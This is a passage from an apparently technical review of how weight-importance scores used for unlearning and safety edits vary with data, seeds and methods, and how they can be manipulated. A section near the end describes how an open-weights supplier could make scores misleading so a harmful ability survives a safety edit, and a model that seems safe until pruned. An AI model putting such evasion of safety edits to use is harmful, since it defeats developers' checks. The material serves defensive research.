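Overlap falls as regions are added, even if they have a large fixed core, because each new region can only shrink the set of weights that all the regions share and enlarge the set that at least one contains. Suppose every region has 100 weights, of which 80 are always the same and 20 appear in no other region. Two such regions have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. Ten have 80/280, or 0.29, and a hundred have 80/2,080, or 0.04.

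The SNIP result on Llama-2-7B is therefore compatible with ten regions that are 80 per cent identical. It does not prove that they are, because a weight outside the common core may belong to anything from one to nine of the regions. Depending on how those weights are distributed, the common core makes up between 31 and 80 per cent of each region. In every case, two regions share on average at least two thirds of their weights. Li and colleagues describe their results as "low to moderate overlap", which is accurate for ten regions at once but understates the overlap between pairs. No method could reach their ideal of exactly 1 with a finite sample, even if a fixed region existed.

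Shapira and colleagues selected weights for sycophancy three times on resampled examples. On average, two selections shared 69.9 per cent of their weights in one case and 84.7 per cent in another. They also compared the sycophancy weights with weights selected, using only false claims, for the related habit of accepting claims from a source. The overlap fell to 28.2 and 37.5 per cent. Most of the agreement between repeated selections was therefore specific to sycophancy, rather than coming from weights that score highly for everything.

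### The shared weights and ordinary tasks

The corresponding check is less reassuring for safety regions. On Llama-2-7B, removing the top 2 per cent of weights for ordinary instructions from the 1 per cent SNIP regions reduced the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. The overlap is the number of weights common to all ten regions divided by the number found in any of them, so it falls only if the removal takes a larger share of the common weights than of the total. The weights on which all ten datasets agreed were therefore more likely than the others to be weights that ordinary tasks need. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model has to understand a question before it can refuse it.

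Deleting weights to remove a behaviour is most likely to damage other abilities when every dataset selects those weights. For freezing, combining the regions that different datasets select makes more sense than using only the weights they share. At an overlap of 0.29, ten regions that each contain 1 per cent of the weights cover at most 2.8 per cent in total, so freezing them all would leave nearly the whole model free to learn. However, studies conflict on whether freezing such regions protects safety at all.

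### Similar questions and different harms

The regions differed partly because the datasets contained different questions. Using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, with the ordinary-task neurons removed, Li and colleagues added the ten datasets one at a time. When the last one added was from the common source shared by nine of them, it reduced the overlap by only 3.3 per cent, and the overlap seemed to be levelling off. When they reversed the order, so that the original paper's dataset came last, it reduced the overlap by 23.7 per cent. An overlap that levels off on samples from one collection may therefore be a poor guide to the overlap on harmful questions from elsewhere.

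They then computed each region from questions about a single kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking, and checked whether similar topics gave similar regions. The correlation between question similarity and region overlap was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, and 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

The evidence for SNIP is thin and comes from only five categories, or ten pairs of categories. On Llama-2-7B, the correlations of 0.51 to 0.55 were not statistically significant. On the 13B model, they were about 0.68 and significant, but each category appears in four of the ten pairs, so the usual significance test probably overstates the certainty. If the correlation is real, a mask for refusing drug questions may leave out weights that matter for refusing questions about violence.

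### No region, a vague boundary or poor methods

Li and colleagues leave open why the regions don't converge. There may be no fixed region, because the parts that produce safe behaviour are spread through the model and vary with the input. A region may exist, but its boundary may be too vague for any cut-off to capture, or the search methods may be too poor to find it. Li and colleagues also suggest that other neurons could take over a region's function after it is frozen.

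The link with topics fits the first explanation. Mask size gives some support to the second, that the regions differ mainly at their edges, since the overlap on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.29 to 0.42 as the SNIP regions grew from 1 to 9 per cent of the weights. However, noisy rankings can produce the same rise, because masks that cover the whole model always agree. It would help to know where the weights missing from one region stand in its ranking. If they are just below the cut-off, the regions differ only at the edges, but if they are far down the list, the datasets point to different weights. The published overlaps don't show this because they compare masks, not positions in the rankings.

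Larger samples would test the third explanation. If regions from the same collection became nearly identical with 10,000 questions each, much of the disagreement would be sampling noise, and any remaining difference between collections would be real. With 128 questions per dataset, the SNIP results mix sampling noise with real differences.

### Noise from the gradient estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) separated noise in the scores from real variation in what the scores measure. They studied circuits in GPT-2 and two versions of a small Llama model on three simple language tasks, such as completing a range of years with a later year. They scored each edge, or connection between two components, by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions. For GPT-2, they also measured these effects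 directly by carrying out the interventions.

The exact effect of an edge varied from input to input, with a standard deviation often about half the average effect. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Better estimates would therefore reduce the variation, but some would remain because an edge's importance depends on the input.

Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and rebuilt the circuit each time. The average overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with reworded prompts. They tentatively suggest an average of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

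Changing the settings made more difference than changing the data. On the task with years, two variants of the method gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they were about equally accurate, differing from the full model on 20 and 19 per cent of inputs. On another task, two circuits shared only one edge, but both failed, differing from the full model on about 69 per cent of inputs, so their low overlap is not evidence of several good explanations. Circuits this small also exaggerate instability compared with masks of millions of weights, because a few borderline edges can change the overlap a great deal.

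### How many examples a score needs

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the standard deviation of a weight's score across examples equals its average, the standard error is about 9 per cent of that average with 128 examples and about 3 per cent with 1,000. Whether this is precise enough depends on how many weights have scores that close to the cut-off, and a large model may have many. Researchers have measured convergence in several ways and got very different results.

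In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) retrained only the 0.5 per cent of BERT's weights with the highest diagonal Fisher scores. This scored 82.6 points on a set of language tasks, compared with 82.5 for retraining the whole model and 76.8 for a random mask of the same size. Computing the Fisher scores from 32 examples was enough to get the best result. But they measured performance after training, not the overlap between masks, and many different masks may train equally well. The true and empirical Fisher scores also performed equally well on this test, although they can differ greatly as measures of curvature.

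Accurate scores seem to need more data. *Affect and Effect* (2026) found that, in models that recognise emotions from recordings of brain activity, the empirical Fisher came close to the true Fisher only with about 500 examples. That number may not apply to other models or data. Soen and Sun (2024) show in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* that the noise in Fisher estimates differs between groups of weights, so a sample big enough for one part of a network may be too small for another.

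*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) measured the overlap between selections directly, though for whole layers and with patching experiments instead of gradients. When ten layers were selected in a Qwen model, the overlap between repeated draws was 0.52 with 10 examples, 0.65 with 30 and 0.69 with 100. Two lists of ten layers therefore shared about seven layers with 10 examples and about eight with 100. Most of the gain came between 10 and 30 examples, and the selections still differed with 100.

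No published study seems to have plotted the overlap of gradient-based safety masks against the number of examples. Eswar and colleagues came closest by comparing masks from small and larger samples of text, but those masks were for general language ability. Many papers use one fixed number of examples. *PALS* (2026), on pruning language models, uses 128 samples and argues that its scores should be stable, but acknowledges that it includes no formal test. A developer can run such a test with little compute by splitting the examples in half, computing a mask from each half and comparing the two.

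### Training seeds

Retraining a model with a different random seed gives much the same accuracy but different weights. Unlearning researchers often train one model and run their method on it several times, which leaves out this variation. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained an image classifier with 75 seeds on each of two label sets and ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained model.

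The table gives the standard deviation between training seeds, in percentage points, when a model had to forget a whole class. Each figure is the square root of the average variance over ten such tests. The table includes Selective Synaptic Dampening, its label-free version, and plain retraining with random labels on the forgotten images, which uses no importance scores.

| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes |
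|---|---|---|
| Selective Synaptic Dampening, original code | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Label-free version, original code | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Label-free version, corrected code | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Random labels, no scores | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The original code for the importance scores combined the gradients within each batch of images before squaring them, as the batched Fisher score does, so the scores changed whenever the images were shuffled. As a result, the method gave different results from run to run, although it was not meant to involve randomness. Lanyon and colleagues corrected this by squaring each image's gradient before combining them, and got the same result every time.

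They report that the correction made the method more stable across training seeds. That is true of accuracy on the other classes, but the variation in accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0.3 points to 21.3. They kept the old selection threshold, and probably enough of the corrected scores exceeded it to erase the class in some copies of the model but not in others. Retuning the threshold might fix this. Until someone tests that, the original method's consistent forgetting is best attributed partly to the coding error and the threshold used with it.

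More runs on one model do not make up for having only one. With I training seeds and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

variance = (variance between training seeds + variance between runs / J) / I

For the original code and the classes to be kept, the variance was about 120 between models and about 40 between runs on the same model. Averaging ten runs on a single model therefore leaves a variance of about 124, while averaging one run on each of ten models leaves about 16.

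The study does not show whether the scores themselves cause the erratic results, because a new seed changes the model, its scores and its response to the edit together. The label-free version gave stable results, so scoring weights does not by itself make the outcome erratic. In a small test on language models, Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model five times on facts about invented people, then tried to make it forget some of them. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the facts to be forgotten, the results covered nearly the whole range from failure to success. Someone editing one finished model can test it directly, so variation across training seeds matters more for judging whether a method will work on the next model.

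### Equally good models with opposite rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some dependence on the seed is unavoidable. Suppose income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information in a lending model. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, a stable ranking must give both models the same order, and a complete ranking cannot call it a tie, so no ranking can be all three. They found this kind of instability in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

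The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many trained models and report ties where the order keeps changing. This helps show which inputs matter in general, but it is less useful for editing weights, because the editor needs to know what one particular model relies on. The theorem concerns inputs and retrained models, so it can't be used to justify a mask that changes when only the scoring examples do.

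### Disagreement between methods

Different scoring methods can also disagree about the same model and input. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of scoring inputs on four datasets. Four used gradients, and the other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, altered the input and measured how the output changed.

In a network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, the gradient methods formed two groups that disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients. This split between methods for scoring inputs corresponds to the difference between scoring weights by gradient size and by weight times gradient.

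Agreement was worse on text. Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest for a news classifier, and most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 per cent of them in the same position. This measure is strict, because two lists with the same words in the same order score zero if one is shifted by a single place. When position was ignored, the plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61 per cent of their top words. On images, the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

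Newer work on language models finds a similar pattern. *PLEX* (2025) compares its own method with LIME on classifiers built from language models. The two methods gave the same top word nearly 80 per cent of the time, but shared only about half of their top three words. The overlap rose again for longer lists, as it must when a list includes most of the words in a short sentence.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between two methods is informative only when both are meant to calculate the same quantity, with the same baseline and model output. A method that gives a different ranking on each run is unstable. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP calculate different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. By this standard, much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found is not evidence that either method is wrong, but users have to know which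 quantity they need.

Few users seem to have a sound way to choose between methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. In a separate study, people were asked how they resolve them, and in 86 per cent of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. A developer editing weights has a better way to decide, because two masks that disagree are two different edits, and the developer can apply each to a copy of the model and compare the results.

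## How scores can be changed without changing what the model does

New scoring examples, a new training seed or a different method can change a ranking. It can also change when someone alters the model or its input in a way that leaves the model's answers the same. Some of these alterations are routine, and others are meant to mislead people who read the scores. Most of the research is on saliency maps, but weight scores can change in this way too, as a network with only two weights shows.

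### Shifting the input

Programmers often subtract a constant from every pixel before giving an image to a network. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether this affects the scores. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, with black as 0 and white as 1, then made a copy for images in which black is −1 and white is 0. Each neuron in the first layer adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum of pixels, so they could cancel the shift exactly by adjusting the copy's first-layer biases. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same answers, with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

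The plain gradient for each pixel was also the same. Gradient × input differed because the pixel values had changed, so black pixels scored zero in the first network and white pixels scored zero in the second. Integrated gradients also changed if the baseline was zero, but not if it was the darkest value in the data, which shifted along with the image. The darkest-value baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a constant. The networks' answers still matched, but the pattern appeared in the heatmap. SmoothGrad did not help because averaging over noisy copies cannot remove an error that all the copies share.

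Even the plain gradient changes for weights. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the pixel's value times the gradient for the neuron's sum, so a weight attached to a black pixel has a gradient of zero in the network where black is 0, but usually not in the one where black is −1. This difference is not a mistake in the score, because two networks that give the same answers can respond differently to the same edit. For that image, deleting the weight does nothing to the first network but changes the neuron's sum in the second.

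### Rescaling two weights

Sometimes the scores change although the effect of deletion does not. Take a network with two weights:

f = w₂ × ReLU(w₁ × x)

With x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6. The gradient for w₁ is w₂ × x = 3, and the gradient for w₂ is w₁ × x = 2. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every x, because the ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and the two factors cancel.

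| Score | w₁ and w₂ before | w₁ and w₂ after | Does the ranking flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 3 and 2 | 0.3 and 20 | Yes |
| Squared gradient | 9 and 4 | 0.09 and 400 | Yes |
| Weight size | 2 and 3 | 20 and 0.3 | Yes |
| Weight × gradient | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | No |

Deleting either weight reduces the output to zero, both before and after the rescaling. Of the four scores, only weight × gradient also stays the same. The Optimal Brain Damage score would stay the same too, because the curvature for w₁ falls by a factor of 100 while the squared weight rises by the same factor.

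*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used this rescaling to show that several measures of how flat the loss is can change while the network's function stays the same. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a similar result for ranking neurons by how much their outputs vary. Rescaling each neuron separately can put the neurons in any order, except those whose output never varies. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the neuron's outgoing weights gives a score that rescaling cannot change. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) pruned ImageNet classifiers with another score that rescaling cannot change and matched the accuracy of pruning by weight size.

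Most current language models do not use plain ReLUs, but they contain other pairs of weight matrices that can be rescaled in the same way. In an attention head, one matrix produces a list of values for each token, and another converts a weighted sum of those lists into the head's output. Multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

How much rescaling matters depends on how the edit uses the score. SalUn compares gradient sizes across the whole network, so rescaling can change its mask. Rescaling doesn't affect Selective Synaptic Dampening, because it changes both of the scores the method compares by the same factor. It also leaves the penalty in elastic weight consolidation unchanged. If a weight becomes ten times as large, its Fisher score falls by a factor of 100, but an equivalent change to the weight is ten times as large, and the penalty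 multiplies the score by the square of that change.

For an edit that retrains the selected weights, the flipped ranking is partly right, because w₂ has a gradient of 20 after the rescaling and will move faster in ordinary training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) observed that rescaling can create gradients large enough to push later training away from the original function. Gradient size still predicts which weights will move, but it no longer indicates how much the model's behaviour depends on them.

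Wang and colleagues suggest checking a saliency method by building two networks that compute the same function and comparing their saliency maps. Rescaling allows the same check for weights, because every weight in the rescaled copy has an exact counterpart in the original. Someone editing a model can rescale a copy, recompute the mask and see whether it has changed, without any training.

### Small changes to an image

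Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to a photograph that people would not notice and that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. In one case, the network still labelled the photograph a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

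After random noise was added, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, although the overall shape of the map changed much less. Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps far more. Integrated gradients was the most resistant of the three methods, but its maps could still be changed. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the maps are correct, since each shows the true gradient for its own image. The maps differ because the network's gradient can differ greatly between two images that look the same.

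Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the new map in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched the map for a cat, and altered another so that its map spelled out a message. This worked for six scoring methods, including integrated gradients and relevance propagation, with 100 images each. The predicted label never changed, and the network's output typically moved by about 0.001.

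Their explanation is curvature, and a network that outputs the larger of its two inputs shows how it works:

f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If x₁ = 1.00 and x₂ = 0.99, the output is 1.00, with a gradient of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If x₁ = 0.99 and x₂ = 1.00, the output is still 1.00, but the gradients have swapped. All the importance has moved from one input to the other, although each changed by only 0.01.

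On a graph with x₁ and x₂ as its axes, the points where the output is 1.00 form a line with a sharp corner. The gradient is always at right angles to this line, so it swings round at the corner. A large ReLU network has many such corners. For smooth networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the direction of the gradient can swing:

change in map ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the surface of equal output

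Ghorbani and colleagues add that the problem tends to grow with the number of inputs, because many tiny changes can together have a large effect on the gradient.

### Models trained to give misleading maps

A person can also change the maps by altering the model instead of the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers to stay accurate while producing misleading maps. In one version, they tried to make the maps highlight the edge of every picture, wherever the object was. With GradCAM, this worked on 82 to 97 per cent of 10,000 photographs not used in the fine-tuning. With a form of relevance propagation, it worked on 88 and 83 per cent for two of the classifiers but only 27 per cent for the third.

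In a harder version, Heo and colleagues tried to swap the maps for "elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures containing both. With relevance propagation, the swap worked about 95 per cent of the time on one classifier, a third of the time on another and never on the last. Across all these manipulations, the classifiers lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. GradCAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests, so a method that passes them can still be manipulated by a dishonest supplier.

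The new maps would have been right if the altered classifiers had changed what they relied on. Heo and colleagues checked this for one classifier with a removal test. Removing pixels in the order given by the original map did almost as much damage to the altered classifier as to the original, so both still relied on much the same parts of the picture. Removing pixels in the order given by the misleading map did less damage than removing them at random. The removal test could therefore detect a manipulation that could not be detected from accuracy figures. Adding random noise to the weights did not undo the manipulation.

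Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why gradient scores can be changed so much without changing what the model does. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The gradients are the weights themselves, so they reveal the discrimination. Suppose the bank adds another input, the tax each applicant has paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Then 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the scoring formula without changing any applicant's score.

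| | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the original score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradients of the altered score | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

Gender now looks negligible, although it has the same influence on real decisions as before. The new gradients are correct for an applicant whose income rises while the tax stays the same, but no such applicant exists.

The same manipulation works on a larger scale with images. Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, and training determines the network's slope only along those variations, which leaves the slope in every other direction free to change. Anders and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, there is another with the same outputs on all realistic data and almost any chosen gradient map. They then trained classifiers on three sets of small images so that every map showed the number 42. The maps came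 close to this target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent.

### Defences and their limits

One defence smooths the corners while computing the scores. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, a similar function that bends gradually:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β makes the bend more gradual. In the network that outputs the larger of two inputs, setting β = 1 gives gradients of 0.5025 and 0.4975, so swapping the inputs barely changes the scores. In experiments, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as many gradient calculations.

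A drawback of smoothing is that the scores describe a slightly different network. With β = 1, the example network outputs about 1.69 instead of 1.00. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can also target the smoothed map, which Dombrowski and colleagues found much harder but still possible.

Developers can instead train the network to have less curvature. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined softplus with two training penalties, one on large weights and one on curvature. They added slight noise to the test images and measured the correlation between the importance maps with and without the noise. With softplus and the penalties, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for the plain gradient and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. Stronger penalties made the maps steadier but the classifier less accurate. The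 test used random noise, which is a much weaker challenge than a search for the most damaging change.

Measuring the curvature exactly takes one backward pass per pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it from random samples. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) could use the exact penalty only on three small tabular datasets. Its own method, which doesn't use curvature, trains the model to have wider gaps between the scores, so that a small disturbance is less likely to reorder them. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that maps also become steadier when a network trains on deliberately altered images.

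These training methods protect an honest developer against altered inputs but offer little protection against a dishonest developer, because Heo and colleagues also managed to manipulate the maps of a network trained on deliberately altered images. Averaging helped more. When they manipulated SmoothGrad's maps convincingly, the right label was among the network's top five guesses about 10 percentage points less often, a loss of accuracy that would be hard to hide.

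Anders and colleagues' own defence discards the part of the gradient that points away from realistic data. In the bank example, this gives scores of about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, whether it is applied to the original score or the altered one. Using the defence on images requires first estimating which variations are realistic. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a set of small colour photographs, and the team expected larger photographs to be harder. Attacks aimed directly at the corrected maps were less successful but still had some success.

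It is not obvious how to apply this defence to weight scores. A collection of photographs shows how real images vary, but there is no similar collection of realistic changes to a model's weights.

### Who could manipulate a score used for a safety edit

A supplier of open weights has the most control over the scores. If a company downloads a model and plans to delete the weights that score highest for writing malware, a supplier who wanted that ability to survive would benefit if other weights scored higher. The rescaling example proves that a ranking by gradient size can change without any change in behaviour, and the altered image classifiers show that training can separate gradient maps from what a model relies on. Dombrowski and colleagues recount a similar result with text, in which Junlin Wang, Tuyls and colleagues combined a language-processing model with a second network that dominated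 the gradients while the predictions stayed similar.

No published study seems to have manipulated gradient scores for weights to defeat a safety edit. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It showed on five language models that a supplier can exploit public pruning scores to make a model that seems safe when downloaded but behaves harmfully once the user prunes it. The scores included Wanda and weight size but no gradient scores. The users in this scenario were also trying to compress the model, not make it safer, so they removed the lowest-ranked weights instead of the highest-ranked ones. Safety edits are plausibly vulnerable too, but this is an inference. Either way, a safety test on the downloaded model is weak evidence about the safety of the edited one.

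Rescaling is the easiest manipulation to counter. An editor can bring paired weight grids to the same magnitude before scoring, or use a score that rescaling does not affect. Neither precaution would stop a supplier who has retrained the model to make its scores misleading.

Someone who contributes scoring data has less control but doesn't need access to the model's weights. Their choice of which harms the questions cover may change the mask, given how much Li and colleagues' safety regions varied between datasets. A malicious choice would be hard to tell from an innocent one. The closest evidence on disguised changes to the examples is Ghorbani and colleagues' test of influence functions, which use weight gradients to estimate which training images most affected a prediction. They tested a network trained to tell roses from sunflowers and computed the gradients only for its last layer. After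 a barely visible change to a test image, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five.

That experiment changed the one image under examination, whereas a safety mask averages over a hundred examples or more. Averaging dilutes the effect of one example with a large gradient, but less so if the gradients are squared first. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 on 127 examples and 20 on one more. The last example contributes 14 per cent of the summed gradients but 76 per cent of the summed squares. A diagonal Fisher score, which averages squared gradients, can therefore depend mostly on one unusual example. Editors can guard against this by limiting how much any example may contribute, or by recomputing the mask with each contributor's data left out in turn.

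Scores may also become misleading by accident. Anders and colleagues point out that training leaves the gradient essentially random in directions that lead away from realistic inputs, so even if nobody has manipulated a model, its map contains noise unrelated to its decisions. For weight scores, a more likely problem is that gradients shrink as a model becomes more certain. If a model refuses questions about drugs with a probability of 0.9999 and questions about fraud with a probability of 0.9, the fraud questions can produce gradients about 1,000 times as large. A mask computed from both would mostly contain weights for refusing fraud, and freezing those weights could leave the drug refusals unprotected. This follows from the formula for the gradient, but how often it happens in practice is unknown.

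Developers could also make the scores misleading by accident if they use them as a training target. For example, they might train a model to concentrate its safety scores in a few weights that are easy to freeze. Heo and colleagues manipulated scores only by adding a penalty on them during fine-tuning, and a well-meant penalty could similarly concentrate the scores while the behaviour still depended on weights throughout the model. A developer could test for this by deleting the low-scoring weights in small groups and checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

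## Whether it matters which weights an unlearning edit changes

An importance score helps with unlearning only if editing high-scoring weights works better than editing others. Many methods assume that it does. SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, retrains the half of a network's weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. The idea is that these weights hold most of what the network should forget, so changing only them should remove it more thoroughly and do less damage to the network's other abilities. Comparing SalUn with other methods can't confirm this, because the methods also differ in their training objectives. A fair test keeps the objective fixed and varies only which weights are edited.

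### One objective with four masks

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran this test on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred, and made the network forget one whole class at a time. They applied SalUn's wrong-label objective to four sets of weights:

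- the half that SalUn selects
- a random half
- the half with the highest diagonal Fisher scores
- all the weights, with no mask.

The starting network, the learning rate and the amount of training were the same each time. The experiment covered ten classes in each collection, with three random seeds. Networks trained from scratch without the relevant class served as a reference.

Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero with the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask. Habbati and colleagues then checked whether the network still represented the class internally. ResNet-18 turns each image into a list of 512 numbers just before classifying it. The researchers averaged the lists for five images of the forgotten class and counted how many other images of that class they could recognise by how close each image's list was to this average.

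| Network | Images recovered, CIFAR-10 (%) | Images recovered, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the recovery figure for the forgotten class was 94.3 per cent before the edits and almost as high after any of them. On CIFAR-100, the measure doesn't distinguish the edited networks from one trained without the class, so Habbati and colleagues use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same internal lists. After the SalUn edit, the probe recognised 98.0 per cent of the forgotten images on CIFAR-10 and 92.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. Changing or removing the mask moved these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

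### Testing for equivalence

Failing to find a difference between two masks is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Habbati and colleagues therefore set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and ran two one-sided tests, one to see if they could rule out that the saliency mask was at least 5 points worse than the random mask, and one to see if they could rule out that it was at least 5 points better. If they can rule out both, the true difference is smaller than 5 points.

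On CIFAR-10, every pair of conditions passed the test with p below 0.001. On CIFAR-100, recovery from five images varied so much between classes that most comparisons were inconclusive, and Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten. The linear probe gave a clear result on both datasets.

However, the margin is too wide for the linear probe. Networks retrained without the class scored 91.8 and 87.4 per cent on the probe, and SalUn's results differ from theirs by only 6.2 points on one collection and 5.1 on the other. A mask could close most of that gap and still count as equivalent. The conclusion holds only because the measured differences were much smaller than the margin.

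The experiment also provides more evidence about forgetting than about harm, because Habbati and colleagues designed it to measure what remains of the forgotten class. They do not dispute the results Fan and colleagues reported for the network's answers.

### Why the masks gave the same result

Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to where the gradients are concentrated. Before any masking, the last two of the network's four blocks and the final classifier layer held about 92 per cent of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81 per cent on CIFAR-100. They argue that most of the change happens in these layers whichever weights the mask selects.

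This explanation is weaker than the main result. Figures in the study's appendix imply that the same parts of the network hold about 94 per cent of its weights, so the gradient is no more concentrated than the weights. A random mask also falls mainly in the late layers, because most of the weights are there. The gradient of the wrong-label objective was somewhat more concentrated than the weights on CIFAR-10, at about 99 per cent, but less concentrated on CIFAR-100, at 89 per cent.

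Another experiment froze the last block and the classifier layer and trained only the earlier layers, which hold a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 per cent, so the network's answers could be changed without editing the late layers. The class could still be detected with the linear probe, but on CIFAR-100, recovery from five images stayed at 59 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent for SalUn. The choice of layers therefore affected how the network arranged the forgotten images internally, though neither edit removed the class.

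Habbati and colleagues also describe the masks for different classes as highly overlapping, which their own figures contradict. Masks for two classes shared about 57 per cent of their weights (an overlap of 0.40), not far above the 50 per cent (0.33) expected by chance. A mask computed from the same images with scrambled labels shared about 80 per cent of its weights with the original. SalUn's masks therefore depend on the images used to compute them, but this dependence did not help the network forget.

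The Fisher mask adds little independent evidence, because it shared about 91 per cent of its weights with the saliency mask on CIFAR-10 and 97 per cent on CIFAR-100. Habbati and colleagues computed the Fisher scores from whole batches of images, which makes them more like the saliency scores.

The network failed to forget the class mainly because of the training objective. Training on wrong labels changes the network's answers but can do so without removing its internal representation of the class. The class remained recoverable even when every weight was trained on this objective, so a better ranking of the weights alone was unlikely to help. The score's only shortcoming here was that using it to choose weights did not improve on the objective alone.

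How far this extends to safety edits is uncertain. The networks were small image classifiers, the forget sets were whole classes and the masks covered half the weights. The saliency mask also had no consistent advantage in a check with masks covering 10 to 70 per cent of the weights, but that check included only three classes in each collection. Masks for language models often cover far less than 10 per cent of the weights.

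### Resetting weights instead of retraining them

The best evidence that the choice of weights does matter also comes from image classifiers. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) builds on research into where networks memorise individual training images. Its method scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient on the forget set. It then scores each channel, a group of weights that together produce one output, by the average of its highest-scoring weights. Finally, it resets the top-scoring channels, erasing what they learned, and retrains only those channels on the retain set.

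They compared several ways of choosing weights against random masks with the same structure and the same number of weights in each layer, a stricter control than Habbati and colleagues used. The forget set was half the images from two CIFAR-10 classes. A network retrained without those images would still recognise many of them because it had learned from the other half, so the aim was to match that network's accuracy on them, not to reach zero. The table shows how far each edited network's accuracy was from this target when 16 per cent of the weights were reset.

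| How the weights were chosen | Excess accuracy on forget set, chosen weights | Excess accuracy, matched random weights | Test accuracy lost, chosen weights | Test accuracy lost, matched random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
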